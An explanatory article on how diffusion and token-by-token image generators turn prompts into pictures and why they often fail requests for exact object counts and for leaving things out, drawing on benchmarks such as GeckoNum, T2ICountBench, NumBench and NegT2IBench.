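# Why generative image models fail to follow counting and negation instructions

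## How an image generator turns words into a picture

An image generator is a computer model that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These models are now widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week from that company's products alone. The pictures can pass for photographs, but they can also contain obvious mistakes. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) reported that well-known open models still often draw bread when the prompt is "a bakery without bread".

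It is easy to check whether a picture matches the prompts "seven cups", "a desk without a lamp" or "a mouse chasing a cat". A picture matches "seven cups" if it contains exactly seven separate things that people would call cups, including any partly hidden at the edge. No single patch of the picture contains the number seven, so the count has to be right across the whole picture. "A desk without a lamp" has two requirements that can be checked separately: there is a desk, and there is no lamp anywhere. The word "lamp" has to make a lamp less likely here, although naming an object normally makes it more likely. "A mouse chasing a cat" requires both animals, with the mouse behind the cat and pursuing it. "A cat chasing a mouse" uses the same words, so only their order distinguishes the two prompts.

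### One prompt, step by step

Most leading image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, and later systems are mostly variations on it.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It tends to keep short common words whole but often splits others. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one widely used tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of captions.

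The text encoder then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It processes all the tokens together, so the vector for "mouse" can in principle carry the information that the mouse is doing the chasing. The vectors also carry position, which matters because the denoiser's method of reading text does not itself track word order. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) trained small generators from scratch, including one whose word vectors had no position information. That version could not distinguish between prompts that used the same words in a different order, so it treated a red shape above a blue one the same as a blue shape above a red one. It would also confuse a mouse chasing a cat with a cat chasing a mouse.

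The generator next creates the starting noise, an array of random numbers. A number called the seed determines this array, so the same seed gives the same picture if all other settings are unchanged, and a new seed gives a new one. The array is much smaller than the finished image because Rombach and colleagues moved the whole process into a compressed version of the picture, called the latent space. A separate network, the autoencoder, learns to compress pictures into this form and reconstruct them from it. The autoencoder in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shrinks each side by a factor of 16, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions.

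The denoiser does the drawing. To train it, engineers take a captioned image, compress it, add a known amount of noise, and have the network predict that noise from the corrupted array $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the average of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that was really there and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction. This objective contains no separate term for the number of cups or the absence of a lamp. A caption affects what the network learns only so far as it makes the noise easier to predict.

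Generation starts from pure noise, with no hidden image to recover. The denoiser predicts which part of the noise to remove, the sampler, a fixed procedure, removes some of that part, and the cycle repeats. The number of steps varies widely. Wang and colleagues used 14, while Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 250 in their controlled experiments with *i1*, an openly documented generator from Princeton. In one of Wang and colleagues' small models, the component that takes in relation words such as "above" is active at step 0, before there is any picture, and the component that takes in shape words peaks around steps 4 to 8. At least in that toy setting, the model determines where things go before it determines what they look like. After the last step, the autoencoder's second half converts the array into pixels in a single pass.

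Zeng and colleagues note that most leading systems now train with flow matching. In this method, the network predicts a direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself, but the sequence of encoder, starting noise, repeated steps and decoder stays the same.

### How the picture takes in the words

The link between text and picture is cross-attention. At every step, each position in the emerging picture produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

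$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

with the queries $Q$ from the picture, the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text, and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. Multiplying a query by each key gives one score per token. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. A spot where an ear is forming might take 0.7 of its text information from "mouse", 0.2 from "chasing" and the rest from other tokens.

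Plotting the attention weights for one word shows where in the picture that word has its effect. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), the maps for "bear" and "bird" highlight the bear and the bird. These maps are easy to read for nouns but much harder for "seven" or "without", which don't correspond to a particular place. Exclusions are also difficult because softmax weights are never negative. Attention alone can reduce the influence of the word "lamp" on a picture of a desk, but it can't subtract the word unless the encoder or the learned matrices have already turned "without a lamp" into something that steers the picture away from lamps.

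Newer models often drop the separate cross-attention layers and put picture tokens and word tokens in one sequence, where every token can attend to every other. Zeng and colleagues distinguish single-stream models, which use the same parameters for both kinds of token, from dual-stream models, which keep separate parameters for text and image. In both designs, picture positions still draw on word tokens, and that part can reasonably still be called cross-attention. Some of these models also use the text in a second way. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 also compresses the whole caption into one vector made from CLIP's outputs and uses it, together with the noise level, to adjust every block of the network. A single vector has little room to record how the things in a caption relate, such as who is chasing whom.

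### Guidance

A denoiser that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they deleted the condition (in text-to-image models, the caption) at random for some fraction of examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time the system makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

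$$e_{\text{guided}} = e_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(e_{\text{cond}} - e_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $e_{\text{cond}}$ is the prediction with the prompt, $e_{\text{uncond}}$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is a number that the user or developer chooses. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a $w$ that is smaller by one.) The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. With $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $w = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Values above 1 move the result further in the same direction. For example, if an entry in the array is 0.50 without the prompt and 0.60 with it, then $w = 4.5$, the setting in Wang and colleagues' experiments, raises it to 0.95. Zeng and colleagues' baseline used a scale of 12.

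Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance makes individual images better but less varied. Guidance also causes trouble for the three prompts above because it enlarges whatever difference the prompt made to the prediction, right or wrong. If the encoded phrase "without a lamp" shifts the prediction slightly towards lamps, a larger $w$ shifts it further. A negative prompt, a separate input that names unwanted content, usually replaces the empty prompt in this same formula.

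### Which text encoders are in use

CLIP was the first text encoder in the Stable Diffusion line. According to *oboro* (2025), it was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to place each image close to its own caption in a shared vector space. T5 is a text-only model from Google, trained to fill in missing stretches of text. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives 4.7 billion parameters for the large T5 encoder and 354 million for the CLIP encoder it tested.

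Since then developers have moved to the kind of language model used in chatbots, often one that also accepts images. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes an "overarching shift" in that direction. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing an encoder that accepts both text and images: its training has already aligned words with images, it keeps the language ability of a text-only model, and it can take an image as input for editing. The generator in *Lens* (2026) instead uses GPT-OSS, a text-only language model with 20 billion parameters.

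| Generator | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | CLIP | *oboro* |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5 and two versions of CLIP | Spingarn and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | T5, plus a summary vector from CLIP | Spingarn and colleagues |
| FLUX.2 Klein | Qwen3 (language model) | Spingarn and colleagues |
| Lens | GPT-OSS (language model) | *Lens* |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL (language model that accepts images) | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
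| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL (language model that accepts images) | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |

A bigger or newer encoder is not always better. When Zeng and colleagues swapped encoders while keeping the rest of their set-up fixed, recent relatives of T5 did better than chatbot-style models, and size did not reliably predict performance. The choice of which language model layer supplies the vectors also matters. *A Comprehensive Study* found that the last layer alone does worse than T5, yet Qwen-Image uses the last layer. In nearly all these systems, the developers take an encoder trained for another purpose and leave it unchanged, so the denoiser has to learn to use whatever the vectors contain.

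### Drawing token by token, and planning first

Some generators treat a picture as a sequence of tokens. An autoencoder converts patches of the image into tokens, and the model predicts these one at a time from the prompt and all the picture tokens so far. Each prediction involves chance, and no single array of starting noise fixes the layout. A diffusion model forms all seven cups at once, whereas a token-by-token model that works row by row completes some cups before it starts the next ones, and can condition the later cups on the earlier ones.

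OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT's image generator as a token-by-token model, unlike DALL·E, the company's earlier diffusion system. The newer generator may combine both methods, because a sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard describing a transformer that produces tokens and a diffusion stage that turns them into pixels. The whiteboard is weak evidence of how the generator works, since it is only part of a generated image. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) took a more direct approach and trained a classifier to identify the type of decoder from the images themselves.

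Some newer systems add a controller, usually a language model, that decides how to use the image generator (Huang, Tu and colleagues, *Agentic Visual Generation*, 2026). In the simplest arrangement, the controller only rewrites the prompt or plans a layout, with a box for each object, and passes this to an unchanged generator. Other controllers choose among tools, or inspect the result and try again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and web search to image generation, and Google's *Nano Banana image generation* documentation describes a similar process for its Nano Banana Pro model.

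These changes are recent. ChatGPT's token-by-token generator came out in March 2025, and Qwen-Image, with its image-reading encoder, came out in August 2025. OpenAI released its thinking mode in April 2026, Images 2.5 that September (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026), and Images 2.6 in November.

Prompt rewriting also makes a correct picture harder to interpret. If a commercial system draws exactly seven cups, the denoiser may have produced the right number from the original wording, or a language model may have first changed "seven cups" to "a row of four cups above a row of three". Open models are better for studying causes because a researcher can hold the seed fixed, replace the encoder and inspect the attention weights.

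### Models that read images, and ways to score a picture

Vision-language models take in both images and text, and there are two main kinds. CLIP and similar models score how well an image matches a piece of text. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the score comes from the angle between the two vectors. Such a model can rank "seven cups" above "seven dogs" for a given photograph, but it cannot generate an answer such as "six". Question-answering models feed the image into a language model as extra tokens and output text, so a user can ask how many cups are on the table.

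Both kinds of vision-language model are used throughout the generation pipeline. CLIP's text half and Qwen3-VL serve as encoders. The Qwen team also used CLIP scores to remove training images whose captions matched poorly, and Zeng and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-VL to caption their training images. Vision-language models make mistakes with counts, negations and relations that resemble those of the generators. Spingarn and colleagues cite earlier work that found CLIP largely insensitive to word order, so it may give a picture of a cat chasing a mouse nearly the same score for "a cat chasing a mouse" as for "a mouse chasing a cat". Such a weakness can enter a generator through its encoder or its training data, and then go undetected because the model judging the images has it too.

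The most direct way to score a picture is to have people look at it and count. Object detectors do this at scale by marking and labelling each object, and a program then compares the count with the prompt. For plain coloured shapes, Wang and colleagues needed only standard image-processing code. Question-answering models can check a wider range of requirements. TIFA, which Park and colleagues used, breaks a prompt into questions and has such a model answer them from the picture, so the model's errors affect the score. Park and colleagues also report PickScore, which predicts which image people would prefer, but people may well prefer an attractive picture with the wrong number of objects.

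## Asking for an exact number of objects

The prompt "seven cups" requires exactly seven, so a picture of six or eight cups fails. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement from the psychology of counting, the abstraction principle, under which "two" means the same quantity whether the things are apples or letters. A generator that reliably draws two dogs but not two corkscrews has probably learned what pictures of two dogs look like without learning what "two" means.

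"A few candles" differs from a request for an exact number because more than one count is correct. To test such phrases, Kajić and colleagues showed people each picture and asked whether it had no candles, only a few or many. Zero is an exact number, but drawing it requires leaving out something the prompt names, so it belongs with exclusions such as "a desk without a lamp". All twelve generators in their study did worse on zero than on "a few" or "many".

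People can tell at a glance, without counting, how many objects there are in a group of up to about four, and they make almost no errors. Psychologists call this subitizing. A generator that draws three objects correctly may have learned a few familiar arrangements, so success with small numbers is weak evidence that it can count.

### Counting and estimating produce different errors

Counting means pairing each object with the next number until no objects remain. It is slow but exact, and a person who can count seven cups can count seventy the same way. Estimating is fast but approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the number of objects (Weber's law). Someone whose estimates are typically off by 1 at 10 objects will typically be off by 3 at 30.

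Suppose that requests for $n$ objects produce $\mu(n)$ objects on average, with a spread of $\sigma(n)$. Weber's law is then $\sigma(n) = k\,\mu(n)$ for some constant $k$, or in logarithms

$$\log \sigma(n) = \log k + \log \mu(n),$$

which is a straight line with slope 1. A careless counter who misses each object independently with probability $p$ has a spread of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which gives a slope of only 1/2. Errors that grow in full proportion to the number therefore look like estimation.

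In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) applied this test to three image generators. They asked for one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots, aimed for 50 images per condition, and counted the results by hand. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the right number 33.3% of the time, DALL·E 2 38.7% and DALL·E 3 47.7%. DALL·E 3 came closest to Weber's law, with slopes between 0.85 and 1.10 for the four kinds of object, none significantly different from 1. Results for the two older models were mixed, with slopes from 0.60 to 1.53 in the cases where a line fit the data.

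This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each line is based on at most ten points, and Testolin and colleagues discarded and replaced any image with more than 20 objects, which removed the largest errors. DALL·E 3 also made a few mistakes on sets of one to four, where people make almost none.

They also graded the generators with a standard from research on children. An "n-knower" gives n objects at least 67% of the time when asked for n, and gives n at most half as often when asked for another number. Stable Diffusion qualified as a two-knower, DALL·E 2 as a three-knower and DALL·E 3 as a four-knower. Children typically go straight from being four-knowers to counting without an upper limit. GPT-4V and Gemini, two vision-language models that were asked to count objects in given pictures, qualified as six-knowers, a stage that researchers never see in children.

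### The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025

Kajić and colleagues built GeckoNum, a set of 1,386 prompts, and tested twelve generators from five families on it. Each generator made five images per prompt. Five people counted the objects in each image without seeing the prompt, and the researchers used the most common answer as the count. On exact numbers, DALL·E 3 scored highest at 45.2%, ahead of Midjourney v6 at 42.5% and Stable Diffusion 3 at 40.0%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored lowest at 20.3%.

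DALL·E 3's accuracy fell 18 percentage points between one and two objects, another 9 between two and three, and 23 between three and four. Its average over that range was about 70%, which implies accuracy of roughly 94% for one object and 44% for four. The figure for four is well below the 67% required to count as a four-knower. DALL·E 3 did about as well on rare things such as axolotls and trowels (72%) as on common ones (69%), so rare nouns don't explain the gap.

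Several results suggest that the generators lacked an abstract concept of number. For requests of one to four, ten of the twelve were more accurate when the number was written as a word ("three") than as a digit ("3"), and Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy rose from 51% with digits to 70% with words. Nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. Adding a second kind of object to the prompt also reduced accuracy, by 19 points for DALL·E 3 on "two". All twelve tended to draw too many objects, and the Imagen models were prone to draw several pistachios, olives or cookies when the prompt asked for one.

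A year later, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 15 objects. Its benchmark, T2ICountBench, tested each of 15 generators on 525 prompts with varied objects, scenes and styles. Google's Imagen-3 was the most accurate at 43%, and Recraft V3 was the least accurate at 25%. Accuracy was roughly 60% to 80% for one to five objects and 10% to 30% for six to ten. For eleven to fifteen, only three generators exceeded 10%.

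Even these figures overstate how often a single image is right, because a prompt passed if any one of its four images was right. If each image succeeds independently with probability $p$, the pass rate is $1-(1-p)^4$, so a pass rate of 70% requires only $p \approx 0.26$. Images from the same prompt probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would put the rate for a single image between 26% and 70%.

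Accuracy also varied with the setting. It averaged 42% for objects in a home and 21% for objects in a city, and Imagen-3 fell from 58% to 16%. A city street usually contains people, trees and furniture that the prompt didn't ask for, and any that match the requested noun are included in the count.

### What newer generators score

Newer generators are much better at small numbers. The prompts in GenEval, an automated test from 2023, request at most four objects. Recent models score about 0.90 on it overall, which is one reason researchers built a harder successor, GenEval 2. Human counts are more informative. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked generators for two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights, and for three to six parts of one object, such as the drawers of a dresser or the leaflets of a clover. One of the researchers judged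 1,140 images from each generator. To test larger groups, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, paid people who hadn't seen the prompts to count the objects in images of 16 everyday object types.

| Generator | Requested number | Exactly right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 2–6 | 92% | Li and colleagues |
| Z-Image | 2–6 | 71% | Li and colleagues |
| FLUX.2-dev | 2–6 | 67% | Li and colleagues |
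| Qwen-Image | 12–30 | 21% | Yue and Vance |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 12–30 | 13% | Yue and Vance |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 12–30 | 4% | Yue and Vance |
| SDXL | 12–30 | 3% | Yue and Vance |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12–30 | 0% | Yue and Vance |

The best open model in these tests is now fairly reliable up to about six objects and wrong most of the time past ten. Exact-match rates can't show whether the number word still affects how many objects appear at those higher counts. FLUX.2-dev probably counts better than its result suggests. It often put several signal heads on one pole, so the judges could use only 16% of its traffic-light pictures. Without traffic lights, its score would be between 75% and 80%.

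Li and colleagues mainly tested whether vision-language models can replace human judges, and the results are discouraging. Human judges put Qwen-Image-2512 about 25 points ahead of FLUX.2-dev. All 20 automated set-ups shrank that lead, by between 7.5 and 25 points. Four set-ups that also scored Z-Image placed it below FLUX.2-dev, the reverse of the human order. GPT-5.5, a stronger judge, still agreed with the human count on only 60% of the usable clover pictures.

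*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) provides the closest thing to an independent counting score for the newest commercial generators. Its 801 difficult prompts include a "quantity and precision" category, in which a picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro passed 17.1% of these tasks, GPT-Image-2.5 13.2%, Nano Banana 2 6.8% and GPT-Image-2 5.2%. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, passed 40.8%. It drew its pictures by writing a web page, and a program can draw exactly 35 circles with a simple loop.

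These numbers are weak evidence of how well a model handles a prompt like "seven cups", because the category also includes angles, proportions and instrument readings, and Hu and colleagues deliberately removed easy tasks. They used GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, along with three other models, to decide which tasks were hard, so the filter may have lowered those two models' scores in particular. An automated grader draws a box around each object and counts the boxes. In a check, it agreed with people on 95.7% of the hard questions. A search found no independent results on plain counting prompts for GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana Pro or Nano Banana 2, and none of any kind for Qwen Image 3.

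### NumBench: from 1 to 100

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger object counts. Its 160,000 base prompts use every number from 1 to 100 equally often and draw objects from 1,600 categories. Half name one kind of object and half name two. Each prompt comes in four versions, with or without a layout instruction and with or without words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", for a total of 640,000.

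The researchers tested nine systems. They ran four on their own machines, using every prompt: the open models SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev], plus CountGen and Bounded Attention, two research methods for controlling the number or placement of objects. They gave a balanced sample of 3,200 prompts to five commercial systems: OpenAI's image generator, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok. Each system made four images per prompt, for a total of more than 10 million images.

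Three object detectors counted the objects. If the prompt specifies $r$ objects of one kind and the detectors find $d$, the relative error for that kind is $e = |d-r|/r$. The score is 1 minus the average of $e$ over all the kinds of object in the prompt, or 0 if that would be negative.

The score gives partial credit. If a prompt asks for ten cups and the image has eight, it would score 0.8, while an exact-match test would score it 0. If the prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the image has five cats, the total is right but the score is 1/6. The score also weights each object by the detectors' confidence, so ten clear cups, each detected with 0.9 confidence, count as nine. A score of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that 55% of the images were right.

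Scores for prompts with one kind of object fell steeply across the range:

| System | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |

The scores in the last column are very low because seven confidently detected objects would score about 0.08 on a request for 90. Commercial systems followed the same pattern, with none reaching 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects or exceeding 0.16 for 76 to 100. When prompts included two kinds of object, Bounded Attention overtook CountGen in every range, perhaps because it controls where each subject goes.

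The commercial results do not apply to today's products. Wadhwa and colleagues collected the images between January 2025 and July 2026. The OpenAI images date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3, just before OpenAI introduced its token-by-token generator.

SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] also score almost the same, which is odd because Yue and Vance found a clear gap between SDXL and a smaller FLUX.2 model. One possible reason is that half of the NumBench prompts ask for blurred, merged or otherwise spoiled objects, which would lower even a good generator's score. Partial credit can also hide differences. Yue and Vance calculated that a generator that always drew sixteen objects would have an average relative error of only 0.27 on requests for 12 to 30 objects. It would score 0.73 on a scale like NumBench's while ignoring the requested number.

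The requested number mattered more than anything else Wadhwa and colleagues varied. On average, the worst count range scored 81% below the best. The gap was 57% for layout, 51% for one kind of object versus two, and 45% for the "blurry" and "merged" wording.

Among the layout instructions, a grid did best, with an average score of 0.45, compared with 0.32 for a random arrangement and 0.31 for a natural scene. This comparison left out prompts with no layout instruction. Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt and found that adding rows and columns lowered accuracy from 42% to 34%. Their wording was sometimes awkward, since a prime number such as 13 produced a request for one row of thirteen. Together, the two results suggest that a plain prompt may work better than any of the layouts tested.

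To check the detectors, three people counted the objects in 14,400 of the images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.82 for requests of 1 to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50 and 0.33 for 76 to 100. The correlation between detectors and people was above 0.80 up to 50 objects but only about 0.40 for 76 to 100. The study gives no separate figures for 51 to 75. Because even people disagree about the count in very crowded images, Wadhwa and colleagues treat everything above 50 as a stress test. The fall in scores between 1 and 50 is much better supported. It is also consistent with results on 243 more natural prompts, all for fewer than ten objects, on which no system scored above 0.67.

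### What happens if objects land on top of each other

Wadhwa and colleagues also offer a simple model of why larger numbers are harder. Suppose a picture has room for $M$ separate objects at the size the generator draws them, and each of $n$ requested objects lands in one of these $M$ regions at random. Two objects in the same region merge into one. The probability that all of them stay apart is

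$$P(\text{all apart}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{M}\right).$$

This is the birthday problem, with regions in place of days. With 10 objects and 50 regions, the second object lands in a different region from the first with probability 49/50, the third lands in a different region from both with probability 48/50, and so on. The product is about 0.38, so the picture would have the wrong number of objects about 62% of the time, even though it has room for 50.

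The average loss is easier to calculate. A given region stays empty if all 10 objects miss it, which has probability $(49/50)^{10} \approx 0.817$. On average, then, about 18.3% of the 50 regions are occupied. That makes 9.15 visible objects and a loss of about 0.85. While $n$ is small compared with $M$, the loss is close to the number of pairs divided by the number of regions:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}.$$

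Doubling the number of objects requested therefore roughly quadruples the loss. With 20 objects in the same 50 regions, the average loss is about 3.4 objects, and the chance that the picture shows exactly 20 is about 1%.

In a second version of the model, each object goes to an unused region with probability $\lambda$ and lands at random otherwise. This multiplies the loss by roughly $1-\lambda$. With 10 objects, the average loss falls from 0.85 objects to about 0.44 if $\lambda$ is one half, and to zero if $\lambda$ is 1. Arranging the objects in a grid should help by raising $\lambda$. The grid scores fit that prediction, but they also fit other explanations, because objects in a grid may be larger, overlap less or stand against a plainer background, which would make them easier for detectors to find. Under this model, enlarging a finished picture won't help, because it doesn't separate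 cups that have already merged.

Nobody has measured $M$ for a real generator, and 50 is only an example. Independent placement is also a doubtful assumption for a diffusion model, which forms all parts of the picture together. Wadhwa and colleagues present the independent-placement model as a deliberately simple baseline. Merging may well account for some of the missing objects in crowded pictures.

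The model does not fit the errors with small numbers. It predicts no failures for a single object, which has nothing to collide with, yet generators sometimes get "one" wrong. For two objects it predicts a failure rate of $1/M$, so DALL·E 3's 18-point drop between one and two would require a picture with only five or six regions, too few to hold ten separate objects.

Collisions can only remove objects, so the model cannot account for overcounting, which was common in GeckoNum. All twelve generators tended to draw more objects than the prompt requested. The model also leaves out the number of objects that a generator usually puts in a certain kind of picture. Guo and colleagues saw a likely example of this effect when they asked for eight trees in a city. The generators often drew more than eight and put many of the extra trees in the background, as on a real tree-lined street.

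## Asking for something to be left out

A user can ask for something to be left out of a picture in several ways, some of which are easier for a generator to follow than others. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) sorts negations by form. Syntactic negation uses a separate word, as in "no lamp", "without a lamp" or "not on the table". Morphological negation adds a prefix or suffix, as in "unlit". Lexical negation uses a word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" for "not clean". A generator that has learned nothing about "not" can still draw a dirty shirt, because "dirty" describes what belongs in the picture, while "not clean" mentions only the quality to avoid.

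Negations also differ in their target. "A desk without a lamp" excludes an object, "a non-red cup" excludes an attribute, and "a cup that is not above the plate" excludes a relation. When the target is an attribute or a relation, the objects themselves still have to appear. In logical notation, "a non-red cup" requires

$$\exists x\,(\text{cup}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{red}(x)),$$

which means that there is something that is a cup and isn't red. "No red cup" requires only $\neg\exists x\,(\text{cup}(x) \wedge \text{red}(x))$, and a picture of an empty table satisfies that.

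### A room without an elephant

In early 2025, people began asking chatbots for a picture of a room without an elephant. A commenter on Language Log's *Another elephant in the room* (2025) tried it on Microsoft Copilot and got a room with a tiny elephant in the middle. After a complaint, Copilot apologised and offered an empty room, but produced one with a bigger elephant. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a user asked for a room without a bear rug and got a bear and a rug. Such requests don't always fail, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*.

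The prompt "a room" would almost never produce an elephant, because ordinary rooms don't contain them. If "a room without an elephant" does produce one, the words "without an elephant" probably caused it. We can test this by comparing the share of pictures that contain an elephant for three prompts: "a room with an elephant" ($p_{\text{asked}}$), "a room" ($p_{\text{silent}}$) and "a room without an elephant" ($p_{\text{excluded}}$).

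If a generator ignores the negation, $p_{\text{excluded}}$ is about the same as $p_{\text{asked}}$. If it partly suppresses the elephant, $p_{\text{excluded}}$ is lower than $p_{\text{asked}}$ but still well above zero. If it inverts the instruction, $p_{\text{excluded}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{asked}}$. Partial suppression can still leave the user worse off than not mentioning elephants. Suppose elephants appear in 99% of images when the user asks for one, 60% when the user asks for none, and 0% when the prompt doesn't mention them. The word "without" has removed many elephants, but leaving them out of the prompt would have removed them all.

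A generator may also produce a correct picture by accident. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a cup that is not flying". Cups rarely fly, so a generator can pass even if it ignores the word "not". It can also pass a check for the absence of a wooden bench by drawing no bench, but that picture fails the prompt "a non-wooden bench".

### DALL·E 3 in 2024

In an early test reported in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for "something that is not a potato", and did the same with a knife, a spoon, a frog, a sheep and a snail. A picture chosen at random would almost always satisfy such a request. Participants looked at grids of 18 images and clicked on the ones that matched the prompt. (The study had 178 participants across four experiments.) When DALL·E 3 received the wording unchanged, the average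 match rate was only 12.3%.

In OpenAI's standard set-up, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt first, and the match rate rose to 40.7%. Conwell and colleagues estimated that about 13% of the rewrites replaced the unwanted object with something else, such as an apple instead of the potato. They expected these to work almost every time, since no negation was left. About 71% still mentioned the potato but also suggested other objects, and many of the resulting pictures showed the potato alongside the additions. The other 16% changed little. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from GPT-4 removing or diluting the negation before DALL·E 3 received the prompt.

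### The same statement, required and forbidden

Conwell and colleagues used six objects and one generator, and had no matching positive prompts. NegT2IBench, which Elfatairy and colleagues released in October 2026, is far larger and matches negated prompts with positive ones. Its 4,800 prompts contain up to two positive statements and up to two negated ones, about colour, material, direction, distance, relative size or depth. For example, it pairs "a red cup" with "a non-red cup", and "the backpack is above the parking meter" with "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Prompts with the same number of statements in a category name the same number of objects, which separates the effect of negation from that of a longer prompt with more objects.

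The benchmark also guards against both kinds of accident. A language model selected combinations that could plausibly appear in a picture, so that each negation rules out a real possibility. A statement can pass only if an object detector finds every named object, with no extra copies. Other software compares each object with a list of colours or materials, measures the objects' outlines and estimates their depth.

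Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven configurations of open models, with four images per prompt, for a total of 211,200 images. They left the negative-prompt field empty, so the exclusion had to come from the prompt itself. Nine of the eleven did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement, by an average of 22.7 percentage points. These are the results for eight of them:

| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement | Two of each |
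|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev (4-bit) | 76.3% | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 5.2% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 6.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 8.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 3.8% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 4.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 0.5% |

FLUX.2-dev was best at drawing what was requested, while Janus-Pro-7B, a token-by-token model, was best at leaving things out. But a small drop between the first two columns can reflect a weak generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better on negated statements, most likely because a model that often fails to draw a red cup on request will also often fail to draw one when told to avoid red.

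Accuracy fell most for colour, from an average of 85.0% across the configurations when the prompt required a colour to 31.3% when it excluded one. A generator that ignored the "non-" in "non-red cup" would have passed at most about 15% of the time, so the prefix had some effect. But excluding a colour probably still worked worse than not mentioning it. If a plain "cup" came out in each of the benchmark's ten colours equally often, 90% of cups would be non-red. The real figure is unknown because the benchmark has no prompts that leave the colour out, a control that Elfatairy and colleagues propose for future work.

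The proximity score barely fell under negation, from 45.8% to 43.2%. The generators seem to have hardly followed "near" and "far" even without "not", so the small drop doesn't show that they understand "not far from". The scoring software classifies every pair of objects as either near or far, and the prompts use the two terms about equally often. A generator that ignored both terms would therefore pass about half the time, with or without "not", less the images with missing or surplus objects. The observed scores are close to that. Across all six categories, higher scores on positive statements went with larger drops (rank correlation 0.94).

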